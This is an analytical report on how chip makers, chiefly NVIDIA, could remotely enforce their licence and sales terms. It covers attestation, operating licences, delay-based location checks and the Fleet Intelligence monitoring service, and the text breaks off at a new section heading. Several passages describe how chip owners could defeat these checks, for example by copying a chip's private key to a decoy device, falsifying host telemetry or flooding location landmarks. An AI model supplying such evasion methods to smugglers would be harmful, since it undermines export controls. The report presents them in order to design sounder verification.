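# How chip makers could enforce their own terms of service remotely

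## What chip makers' terms are and what enforcing them remotely means

In this report, a chip maker is the company that designs a chip and sells it under its own name, whoever manufactures it. The main example is NVIDIA, the leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence. Chip makers set conditions on who may buy a product, where the buyer may install it and what anyone may do with the software that operates it. These conditions appear in several documents, and "terms of service" here refers to all of them. A company that suspects a breach can write to the customer, refuse the next order or take legal action. It can also enforce its terms remotely, which means detecting the breach or acting on it through the product itself, without physical access to the machine.

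*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why a chip maker might want to enforce its terms remotely. NVIDIA designs some of its graphics processing units (GPUs) for large-scale AI training in data centres and others for gaming. Some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs, connected them and trained AI on them, in breach of NVIDIA's terms. They may do so because gaming chips cost less, or because the data-centre chips fall under export controls. If the chips reported how they were used, NVIDIA could detect such breaches. This reporting would be a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into a chip or its firmware to report on or limit the chip's use.

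O'Gara and colleagues make the argument in one paragraph and name no customer in it. They say a company that can see what its chips are doing can benefit commercially by segmenting its market and holding each product to its intended use. Most of their report concerns governments, and they go on to argue that public bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety free of commercial incentives. The gaming case is therefore weak evidence that private enforcement would make AI safer, but it does give a chip maker a reason to pay for such a mechanism when no law requires it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that closing the gaps in current AI chips would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of technical effort.

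The gaming case also involves consumer GPUs, the product for which researchers have done the least design work. CNAS would put these mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with limited versions on consumer GPUs if governments start to control exports of those too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, excludes consumer GPUs.

### Who agrees to what

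A chip maker's terms come in layers, and different people accept each layer.

The sales contract binds the buyer. On NVIDIA's online marketplace, a customer accepts NVIDIA's *Terms of Sale* (2025) by making a purchase. The customer promises that the goods are for personal or business use and not for resale, and NVIDIA may refuse orders and block anyone it believes has broken the terms. Outside the marketplace, NVIDIA sends its standard conditions of sale when it acknowledges an order, unless the buyer has an individual sales agreement. The terms for a company that buys thousands of chips may therefore not be public.

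The driver licence binds whoever runs the chip. A driver is software on the host computer that operates the chip, passing it work from other programs and returning the results. Users accept NVIDIA's current Driver License Agreement, which the company dates to February 2025, by using the driver, and a company is responsible for what its employees and contractors do with it. The licence also binds people who never dealt with NVIDIA. Someone who buys a used graphics card from a stranger has no sales contract with the manufacturer, but accepts its licence on installing the driver. The rule behind the gaming case is in this licence. It is narrower than O'Gara and colleagues' description suggests, because it bars use of the gaming driver in data centres and does not mention AI training.

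Service agreements cover what the chip maker keeps supplying after the sale, such as cloud access. Customers accept NVIDIA's Cloud Agreement by registering for the service or using it (NVIDIA, 2024). People who rent chips from another company can also come under NVIDIA's terms. For example, the cloud provider STACKIT publishes an NVIDIA end-user licence that customers accept by clicking (NVIDIA, 2024). A single chip in a rented data centre may therefore be covered by a sales contract with its owner, a driver licence with its operator and a click-through licence with the tenant, and the tenant can breach its terms without putting the owner in breach.

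These terms give a chip maker a hold over products it has already sold because the products don't work without other components, including software that the maker only licenses. In an older licence for its GeForce gaming software, NVIDIA explains that using its products requires a graphics board, a personal computer and the software, and that it sells the board but only licenses the software. Under the marketplace terms, too, the buyer gets title to the hardware but the licensors keep title to the software. An owner who breaks the driver licence loses the right to run the driver, automatically and without notice, and must destroy all copies. The owner keeps the board but has no licensed way to use it. Writing a substitute driver would be hard, since NVIDIA also forbids users to reverse engineer the parts it supplies only in binary form.

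That dependence is practical as well as legal. An owner needs new driver versions to fix faults, and NVIDIA accepts no duty to provide support or updates without a separate agreement. A company can therefore put pressure on a customer by withholding updates or support, without touching the chip.

### The technical vocabulary

Firmware is the low-level code that runs below the driver, on the chip or its board. The owner controls the host computer, so they can keep an old driver or tamper with a new one. Firmware is harder to alter if the chip will load only code that carries the maker's cryptographic signature. A company can also update firmware on chips that customers already have, whereas new circuitry requires new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats development time as a central unresolved constraint on hardware off-switches, which let an outside party stop a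 chip from working. New designs take years to reach the market and longer to displace the chips already there.

Telemetry is the stream of measurements a machine sends out about its own state. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, gathers figures on processors, power, temperature and the links between chips, according to Converge Digest. These readings can suggest what a chip is doing but don't prove it, and an owner who controls the host computer may be able to falsify them.

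Attestation is a stronger but narrower kind of report, in which the chip cryptographically signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. A remote verifier then compares that statement with reference values for approved firmware. A genuine match shows which chip answered and that nobody has replaced its firmware, but does not by itself show whether the chip is rendering a film or training a language model. CNAS describes how a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, could let a user prove more, such as how much computation a training run took, without revealing the data. Google already uses the basic technique commercially to verify remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

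An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip must hold to run, or to run at full speed. (The driver licence is a legal text, which a chip cannot read.) In the version that CNAS sketches, a security module on the chip checks for a licence key that needs periodic renewal. If the key expires without being renewed, the module blocks the chip from operating. The licensor can therefore stop the chip without sending it a command. An owner who unplugs the network cable cannot prevent this, because the chip also stops when it receives no new key.

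*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) identifies three features that an existing chip would need for such a scheme. Firmware verification stops the owner from loading code that skips the licence check. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling a genuine older version that lacks the check. Secure memory that keeps its contents without power preserves the record of which permissions the chip has used up when it restarts. Public documentation suggests that NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, has all three, and the paper estimates that such chips could support licensing within a year. That estimate is for a design that remains vulnerable to physical attack. CNAS similarly cautions that chip makers rarely design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip.

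### A rule, a detection, a decision, a restriction

*How to Catch a GPU* divides international AI agreements into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. For a chip maker, it is useful to separate verification from enforcement, because companies can often detect a breach but not stop it. The four parts are then a rule, a way to detect a breach, a decision about how to respond, and a restriction on the product.

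NVIDIA already sells a product with all four. Its virtual GPU software lets virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a shared server, use a data-centre GPU. The rule is that the customer must hold the right licence. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine requests its licence over the network from a licence server when it starts up. If it doesn't get one, it still runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The software then caps the display at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours the cap drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The decision is automatic, based on a timer that engineers set in advance, and nobody at NVIDIA reviews the case. The restrictions lift when the machine acquires a licence, according to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

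The same guide lists some ways of running PC-level applications for which NVIDIA relies on the text of the licence alone. No machine requests permission from a server, and the standard command for checking a GPU's status shows the product as licensed whether or not the customer has paid. In one type of deployment, the customer needs a licence for every concurrent user, but the software checks for only one, and NVIDIA relies on the contract for the rest.

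Remote enforcement is harder for gaming cards than for virtual GPU software. The virtual GPU software only has to check whether a valid licence has arrived, and a customer in good standing can always supply one. No comparable token exists to show that a gaming card is in somebody's bedroom and not in a data centre. NVIDIA would have to infer a breach from indirect signs, some of them wrong, and a timer is poorly suited to handling such evidence. The current driver licence requires users to provide information on request and ends automatically on a breach, but it describes no mechanism that would stop an installed driver from running, so a user could lose the right to the software without either side noticing.

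A chip maker can also detect violations without restricting the chips. Fleet Intelligence reads data from chips without changing how they operate, and NVIDIA has stated that its GPUs contain no remote shutdown mechanism, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). NVIDIA could still respond to what it learned, for instance by refusing the customer's next order, but that would leave the chips running.

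Technical proposals discuss the decision least of the four parts, perhaps because it needs no engineering. Under the driver licence, most disputes that the parties cannot settle themselves go to an arbitrator. A chip maker that slowed a customer's chips on its own evidence would impose the remedy before an arbitrator heard the dispute. Lawyers call this electronic self-help, where a seller or lender disables a product by technical means instead of going to court.

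### Whose rule, and whose key

The same lock can enforce rules set by different parties. CNAS describes the licence key as coming from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", and the choice between them matters a great deal politically. A chip maker may enforce its own rule, as NVIDIA does with virtual GPU licences. It may also enforce a government's rule, for example by disabling chips smuggled past an export ban. Or a regulator may hold the signing key itself, in which case the manufacturer builds the lock but has no say in who gets permission to run.

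This report is about chip makers enforcing their own rules. Those rules overlap with government rules, partly because both the marketplace terms and the driver licence require the customer to obey export law. A buyer who sends a chip to a forbidden destination therefore breaks both the law and the contract, and NVIDIA could respond to the breach without waiting for an official to ask.

Companies also adopt conditions that serve a government's purposes. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to supply location information for US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA had disclosed no penalties for failing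 to comply.

Chip makers also have a commercial interest in remote enforcement. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* points out that a chip maker that builds in an operating licence might win permission to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and CNAS recommends that the US government offer such market access as an incentive. Commercial and policy interests are mixed even in the gaming case. A customer who trains AI on gaming GPUs to save money deprives NVIDIA of a more expensive sale, while one who does it to avoid export-controlled chips is also working around government policy, and NVIDIA might not be able to tell their racks apart.

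## Choosing which terms to enforce

A chip maker that can enforce its terms remotely has to decide which ones to enforce that way, because many are not worth it. For example, under NVIDIA's driver licence dated 25 February 2025, a user who joins a lawsuit against NVIDIA over the driver loses the right to run it. If NVIDIA disabled chips for every breach of that licence, it would also disable the chips of customers who sued over the driver.

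### The terms in their current wording

One sentence of NVIDIA's driver licence restricts the software for its GeForce and Titan gaming cards to cards the user owns, and adds that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". NVIDIA does not define a data centre, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a university's server room or a film studio with 30 cards in a back office. A separate clause forbids anyone to provide commercial hosting with the driver, so a company may not rent out gaming cards even from an ordinary office.

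The data-centre rule goes back at least to December 2017, when Farhan (2017) reported it in *Nvidia Revokes GeForce Driver License For Use In Data Centres*. In an older, undated GeForce licence, NVIDIA made one exception, for blockchain processing, the computation behind cryptocurrencies. The current driver licence has no such exception. A warehouse of cards is a data centre whether they mine cryptocurrency or train AI, so the exception suggests that NVIDIA cared less about where the cards were used than about which customers might otherwise have bought a more expensive product.

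NVIDIA's terms for CUDA protect it against other chip makers. Under NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), dated 7 January 2025, developers may use the CUDA toolkit to develop applications only for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. They also may not reverse-engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for another company's hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, this clause first appeared with CUDA 11.6. The likely targets were ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on other chips, and some Chinese GPU makers. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), dated 24 March 2026 and covering CUDA 13.2, keeps the same section headings.

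The territory and resale conditions are in the marketplace terms, which NVIDIA last changed on 13 October 2025. NVIDIA ships only to the United States, the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Customers may not hide their location with a virtual private network, and NVIDIA may block purchases by region, internet address or device. These conditions apply at the time of purchase, so someone who orders a card in Paris and later moves to Singapore with it does not break the territory rule. A person who sells a used card after two years may have been honest when they promised not to buy it for resale.

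The export condition in the same terms bars the buyer from re-exporting the product without a licence where the law requires one, whether to a restricted country such as Iran or Russia or to a known military user anywhere.

In its enterprise software licence of 7 May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) gives itself much more power to check on customers. The licence covers virtual GPU software and NVIDIA's paid AI software, among other products. The software may collect data to check for compliance. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may audit a customer once a year, or more often after an earlier breach, and resellers may tell NVIDIA what they know. Customers generally may not publish benchmark results without permission. They must also follow NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a set of terms dated 27 June 2024 that prohibits unlawful uses. In an undated agreement for its AI products, NVIDIA requires customers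 to report any known or suspected misuse.

The documents differ on what happens after a breach. The driver licence ends immediately, without notice. Under the CUDA licence, the customer has 30 days after a notice to fix most breaches, although NVIDIA can act immediately if the breach violates its intellectual property. Enterprise customers get written notice and 30 days for a breach they can fix, or five days if they haven't paid. NVIDIA lists its display driver among the products that the CUDA licence covers, so a person who installs both could have 30 days under one document and none under the other. NVIDIA would have to settle which document applied before it automated a response.

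These documents also leave the customer with most of the cost of a mistake by NVIDIA. NVIDIA limits its total liability to $5 under the driver licence and $10 under the CUDA licence, as far as the law allows. For paid enterprise products, the limit is usually what NVIDIA received for the product in the previous 12 months. If NVIDIA misread the evidence and stopped a company's cluster for a week, the company would have to overcome those limits to recover its losses, though courts may not uphold every clause of this kind.

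The enterprise licence may also limit NVIDIA's use of remote enforcement. NVIDIA warrants there that, to its knowledge, its enterprise products contain no malicious code when the customer receives them, and it lists time bombs and disabling code as examples. The same licence covers the virtual GPU software that slows down without a valid permission, so NVIDIA presumably does not regard a licence check as malicious. Customers might still consider an off-switch malicious if they had not known about it. All these terms are NVIDIA's, and AMD, Intel and Google may write theirs differently.

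### Four questions to ask of each term

To decide whether to enforce a term, a chip maker can ask whether a machine can detect a breach, whether the chip holds the evidence, who the breach harms, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. The first two questions are separate because a machine can detect some breaches without evidence from the chip. For example, NVIDIA's web shop can detect an order from a blocked country.

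The question about harm matters because a restriction can hurt people who broke no rule, such as a tenant renting the chip from its owner. Preventing physical danger could justify that more easily than recovering a lost sale. A lesser remedy, such as an invoice or a refused order, may be enough where the only loss is money. The wording of NVIDIA's terms suggests these answers:

| Term and date | Can a machine observe a breach? | Is there evidence on the chip? | Who does a breach harm? | Would a lesser remedy do? |
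|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming driver in data centres (driver licence, February 2025) | Partly, from signs such as many cards working together | Some, but nothing that identifies the building | NVIDIA, through lost sales | Usually: charge the difference or refuse further orders |
| Gaming driver only on cards the user owns (driver licence, February 2025) | No | None, since ownership is a legal fact | NVIDIA | Yes: ask for proof of purchase |
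| No translating CUDA output for other chips (CUDA licence, January 2025) | Rarely | None on NVIDIA's chips | NVIDIA, while rival chip makers benefit | Yes: send a notice, then go to court |
| Shipping only to listed countries (Terms of Sale, October 2025) | Yes, at checkout | None needed | NVIDIA | Yes: refuse the order |
| No buying for resale (Terms of Sale, October 2025) | Partly, from the size of orders | None about the buyer's intention | NVIDIA, and buyers who miss out | Yes: limit quantities |
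| No unlicensed export or military use (Terms of Sale, October 2025) | Location perhaps, military use rarely | Some about location | The public, if the export rules protect it | Not always, once the chips have gone |
| Paid licence for virtual GPUs (enterprise licence, May 2026) | Yes | In the software that runs the virtual GPU | NVIDIA | Yes: slow the software until the customer pays |
| No unapproved benchmark results (enterprise licence, May 2026) | Yes, by searching the web | None | NVIDIA's reputation | Yes: write to the customer |
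| Lawful uses only (Trustworthy AI terms, June 2024) | Rarely | Little | Often people outside the contract | Depends on the offence |

The virtual GPU licence suits remote enforcement best because NVIDIA designed the rule and the check together. According to NVIDIA's documentation for version 14, the software automatically selects the right type of licence for each virtual GPU.

NVIDIA could rewrite the data-centre rule to make it easier to check, but the new rule may be further from what NVIDIA wanted to prevent. For example, it could forbid using more than eight gaming cards on one task, which is closer to something a driver could measure. That rule would catch the film studio with 30 cards in its back office but miss a data centre that rented out hundreds of gaming cards one at a time.

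Redrafting the CUDA translation clause would not let NVIDIA enforce it remotely. The developer translates the program on their own computer, and the translated program runs on another company's chip, so NVIDIA's hardware may not be involved. NVIDIA has to rely on reading published code, customer complaints and the courts.

Benchmark results are easy to find, since people publish them. NVIDIA could link a result to a customer's account and slow that customer's chips. That would be a terrible use of the power, because it would let NVIDIA punish customers for telling others that a product was slow. The clause on lawsuits has the same problem, because NVIDIA always knows who is suing it and could punish them for it. So a term is not necessarily a good candidate for remote enforcement just because breaches are easy to observe.

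Among NVIDIA's existing terms, the ban on unlicensed export is the strongest candidate for remote enforcement. Violations may harm others besides NVIDIA, and refusing the next order does little about chips that have already reached a forbidden user. The ban is also mainly a government rule, which NVIDIA has copied into its contract.

### Why NVIDIA wants two prices

Most of the other terms protect NVIDIA's income. The data-centre rule does so through market segmentation, which means dividing customers into groups and charging each group a different price. Segmentation fails if customers facing the high price can buy the cheap version instead. One solution is to make the cheap version worse on purpose. Economists call the result a damaged good, after *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996), which notes that manufacturers often do this to charge different prices.

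*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a DVD player on which Sharp hid the control for a feature. Sharp could offer two sets of features and keep the savings from making similar players in large numbers. NVIDIA's data-centre rule does something similar by contract. The gaming card keeps all its abilities, but the buyer isn't allowed to use them in a data centre. The rule doesn't affect ordinary gamers, but it also does nothing to stop a buyer who ignores the licence. Remote enforcement would address this by turning the contractual restriction into a technical one. NVIDIA has tried a technical limit before, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards.

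An invented example shows how much money could be at stake. Suppose a million gamers would each pay up to $1,500 for one chip, 100,000 data-centre buyers would each pay up to $20,000 for one, and each chip costs $500 to make. At a single price of $1,500, everyone buys and the company earns $1,000 per chip, or $1.1 billion in total. At a single price of $20,000, only the data-centre buyers buy, and the company earns $19,500 per chip, or $1.95 billion. With two prices, it can charge each group the most that group will pay and earn $2.95 billion.

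| Pricing | Chips sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| One price of $1,500 | 1,100,000 | $1.1 billion |
| One price of $20,000 | 100,000 | $1.95 billion |
| Two prices, and nobody switches | 1,100,000 | $2.95 billion |
| Two prices, and 20% of data-centre buyers switch to the gaming chip | 1,100,000 | $2.58 billion |

In the last case, 20,000 data-centre buyers pay $1,500 instead of $20,000, so the company loses $18,500 on each of them, or $370 million. That is the most it would pay for a mechanism that stopped all the switching. A mechanism that added $10 to the cost of every gaming chip would cost only about $10 million, so it could pay for itself even if it let a fair amount of switching through.

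However, the mechanism could put off gamers, for instance if they disliked a card that reported on them or if the company sometimes slowed the wrong card. The company earns $1,000 from each gamer, so losing 370,000 of them would cost it the whole $370 million.

Who gains from two prices depends on what the company would do otherwise. A company limited to one price would choose $20,000, since that earns more, and gamers would get no chip. Moving to two prices then adds $1 billion to profit and leaves data-centre buyers paying the same as before. If the company sets the gaming price slightly below $1,500, gamers gain too and nobody loses. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, and Deneckere and McAfee point out that damaging goods can produce one. But if competition or a regulator would have held the single price at $1,500, data-centre buyers lose $1.85 billion from the move to two prices,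 and the company gains the same amount.

The breach costs the company $370 million, but the buyers who switch save the same amount, so the breach only transfers money from the company to them. That loss is a weak reason to stop somebody's chips from working. Enforcement could still help gamers by keeping cheap chips on sale. If more than about 54% of data-centre buyers switched, the company would earn more by dropping the $1,500 chip and selling only at $20,000.

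The example leaves out competition and treats the two chips as equally useful in a data centre, which may not be true for large training runs. O'Gara and colleagues describe fast communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, and a buyer who needed it might find gaming cards a poor substitute. Fewer buyers would then switch to gaming cards, and NVIDIA would gain less from stopping them.

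### What a safety term would look like

A safety term would restrict a use because it endangers other people, even if the customer has paid full price. For example, NVIDIA could require any customer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to report the plan to a named public body and show NVIDIA proof of the report. That threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which required developers in the United States to report models above it to the federal government (O'Gara et al.). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

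One chip's records would not be enough to detect such a run. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for NVIDIA's H100, then 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Each chip would do only one hundred-thousandth of the work, so NVIDIA would have to add up records from the whole cluster and know which chips had worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between chips could help establish how a cluster is connected.

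Checking for the report would be much easier, because NVIDIA would not have to judge whether the model was dangerous. The public body could issue a signed receipt, and NVIDIA could check for it as it checks for a virtual GPU licence. If the receipt were missing, a reminder and a deadline might well be enough, because an honest customer could file the report quickly.

The term would also affect few customers. O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of frontier developers, who typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Enforcing the data-centre rule, by contrast, would require NVIDIA to identify a minority of offenders among a huge number of gamers.

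A determined developer could still avoid the reporting rule by dividing a training run between chips from different makers, or by presenting it as several smaller runs. A fixed threshold would also need revision as training methods changed.

NVIDIA's published terms do not limit the size of a training run or require anyone to report one. The closest they come is *Trustworthy AI*, which encourages customers to reduce bias and harm but prohibits only uses that break the law, such as illegal surveillance or harassment. NVIDIA says in its human rights policy that it conducts due diligence on customers but cannot vet and restrict every future use of a general-purpose system containing its GPUs. Its private contracts with large customers could be stricter, as could other chip makers' terms.

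The commercial motive gives a chip maker no reason to write such a term, because it would restrict the customers who pay the high price. In the invented example, someone who trains a dangerous model on 10,000 data-centre chips brings in $195 million of profit. If a safety term drove that customer to a rival, the company would lose all of that profit and gain nothing. The harm from the model would fall mostly on people who never bought a chip. But a data-centre buyer who trains a harmless model on gaming cards costs the company $18,500 a card. A mechanism that NVIDIA built to protect its profits would therefore block the harmless training but not the dangerous training.

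NVIDIA can also protect itself from dangerous uses more cheaply, and without observing any chips, by passing the liability to the customer. In its driver licence, NVIDIA warns that it has not tested the software for uses where failure could cause death or catastrophic damage, including military and medical ones. It does not forbid those uses, but it makes the customer responsible for safety and requires the customer to cover claims against NVIDIA that arise from products developed with the software.

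A law could change NVIDIA's incentives. If a country required developers to report large training runs, an unreported run there would arguably break NVIDIA's existing ban on unlawful uses, so NVIDIA could act without adding a clause. The company might also accept a safety term in exchange for permission to sell to more countries, although O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in their monitoring before relaxing existing export controls.

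## Detecting a breach from the chip

To remotely enforce its ban on unlicensed exports, NVIDIA would first have to detect that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't. Suppose it sells 1,000 data-centre chips to a neocloud in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and wants to check a year later whether they are still there. It can send each chip a request to verify its identity, time the reply to estimate how far away the chip is, and read the telemetry for signs of how the chip is being used.

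### How a chip proves its identity

A serial number is poor proof of identity because anyone can copy one. Attestation relies on a secret instead. Each chip holds a private key, which it uses to sign messages and should never reveal. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce one. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The check then works like this:

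1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip measures its firmware. Each measurement is a short digital fingerprint, and changing even one character of the code would change it.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the challenge together with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and checks that the reply contains the right challenge. An owner who recorded yesterday's reply and played it back would fail here, because the number would be out of date.
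5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.

NVIDIA creates the reference values when it builds the firmware and signs them so nobody can substitute different ones. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the verifier also checks that the certificate behind the reference values is still valid. A customer can run the comparison locally or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result.

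Another company's verifier may still rely on NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority service can check a server's processor and GPU together, but Intel judges only the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA accused the neocloud in Johor of tampering with its firmware, a check through Intel might therefore just return NVIDIA's own judgment.

A valid reply proves that something holding the chip's private key answered after the verifier sent the challenge, and that it reported approved firmware. For the neocloud in Johor, the reply would show that a particular chip was switched on and running genuine code, but not where the chip was or who was using it.

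A missing or failed reply is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's monitoring service has six possible results for this check, including "Pending", "Unsupported" and "Unknown", so a chip can lack a clean pass even if no one has tampered with it. Researchers have also published weaknesses in commercial attestation systems, so even a valid reply is not conclusive when a skilled attacker has the chip.

### Estimating location from delay

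A verifier can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply. A server in a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

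The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply proves little. For example, NVIDIA could check the chips in Johor from a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds would rule out Hong Kong. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong, or in Johor on a congested line.

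Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method in the same way in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The delay lets officials confirm that a chip is no farther away than it should be, but it does not give them its exact location.

This guarantee holds only if the verifier uses the physical speed limit. Many location methods instead convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds, which are slower because traffic takes indirect routes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could beat the typical speed by renting a private fibre or satellite link, which would make the chip look closer than it was. The figure of 200 km per millisecond also applies only to fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km after a round-trip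 delay of 10 milliseconds, which would still rule out Hong Kong if the delay were measured from Singapore.

Using several landmarks narrows the estimate. Each one gives a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip is where the circles overlap. An attacker could interfere with a landmark's clock or flood the landmark with traffic so that it can't take part. O'Gara and colleagues describe a protocol that still works when an attacker controls some of the landmarks.

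The method works much less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark in the city would need a reply within 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. An honest data centre with an ordinary connection might not reply that quickly.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost could be lower, because a demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks.

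Satellite positioning is an alternative, but GPS signals do not penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite services with authenticated signals could be more secure, although owners would probably have to install antennas. They do not resolve how location checks could work in data centres that keep their machines offline for security.

Copied keys are a more serious problem. The delay only measures the distance to the device that signs the reply. If an owner extracted a chip's private key and loaded it onto a second device in Johor, that device could answer the challenges while the original chip ran in Shenzhen. NVIDIA would receive quick replies with valid signatures and conclude that the chip had never moved. A computer in Johor without the key could not achieve this by forwarding the challenges to Shenzhen, because the forwarding would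 add to the delay.

The damage would be greater if many chips shared one key. A single chip left in Johor could then answer location checks for the whole batch, and NVIDIA could not count how many had been moved. Delay-based location therefore needs a separate key for every chip, stored where the owner cannot read it.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software for data centres, which it now offers for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA described it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

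News reports at the time focused on location. According to TRT World, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated an optional feature that used the delay in a chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers to estimate where the chip was. NVIDIA planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the estimate was about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Wccftech said the result indicated the country where the chip was operating. That would be enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to identify which data centre in Johor held it.

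NVIDIA (2026) announced the general release on 11 May 2026. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. The agent reads data from the GPU's driver and from NVIDIA's existing management software, then sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The customer sees the results on a dashboard.

The agent collects each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors. It also monitors the server's processor, disks and network, the connections between GPUs, and the versions of the installed software. On supported chips, the service checks attestation once a day or on demand.

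NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence and describes the agent as read-only. Customers can inspect the code and write sample output to a file to see what the agent collects. The agent cannot change the server's settings or slow or stop a GPU.

According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, an operator can stop the agent, withdraw a server from the service, or run the agent offline and keep the data in local files. The temperature and utilisation readings also pass through a machine the operator controls, so they are easier to falsify than the signed attestation evidence.

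The coverage also varies between generations of chip:

| Generation | Example | Can Fleet Intelligence monitor it? | Can it check attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list the Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips as additions. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation to Blackwell and newer chips that are not running in confidential-computing mode, which protects data while a chip processes it.

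The missing attestation matters because the older chips are the ones smugglers have moved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence does not check attestation for any of these generations. The H100 can prove its identity in other systems, including the demonstration of delay-based location, so the gap is in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip.

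Fleet Intelligence does not help NVIDIA enforce its rule against using the gaming driver in data centres, because NVIDIA offers the service only for data-centre GPUs. Gaming cards in a data centre would not appear on the dashboard.

The service holds location data. In NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information*, each server's record has fields for city, country, coordinates and public internet address, along with the serial numbers of its GPUs. NVIDIA does not explain there how the service obtains the coordinates. Customers can also group servers into "compute zones", which usually stand for a data centre or region, and can edit a zone's GPS coordinates, according to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging* guide. At least some of the location data is therefore declared by the customer rather than measured.

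Customers can download a list of their servers that NVIDIA has digitally signed. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, the list includes each server's location, attestation result, serial numbers and, if it was removed from the service, the removal date. The signature proves that the list came from NVIDIA and hasn't been edited since, but not that the locations are correct. If the system recorded the wrong city, NVIDIA would still sign the list.

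The removal dates could themselves be useful evidence. If 200 of a fleet's 1,000 servers disappeared from the service on the same afternoon, an auditor could ask why. The operator might have shipped them to China, but it might also have sold them lawfully, lost power or decided to stop sharing data.

Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence was unlikely to prevent smuggling because operators could opt out. NVIDIA has since said that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to install it, which weakens that objection for those companies. According to TechRadar, the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about as many as a single leading AI developer uses to train its most advanced systems, so most of NVIDIA's chips are probably not yet covered.

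### Telling AI training from other work

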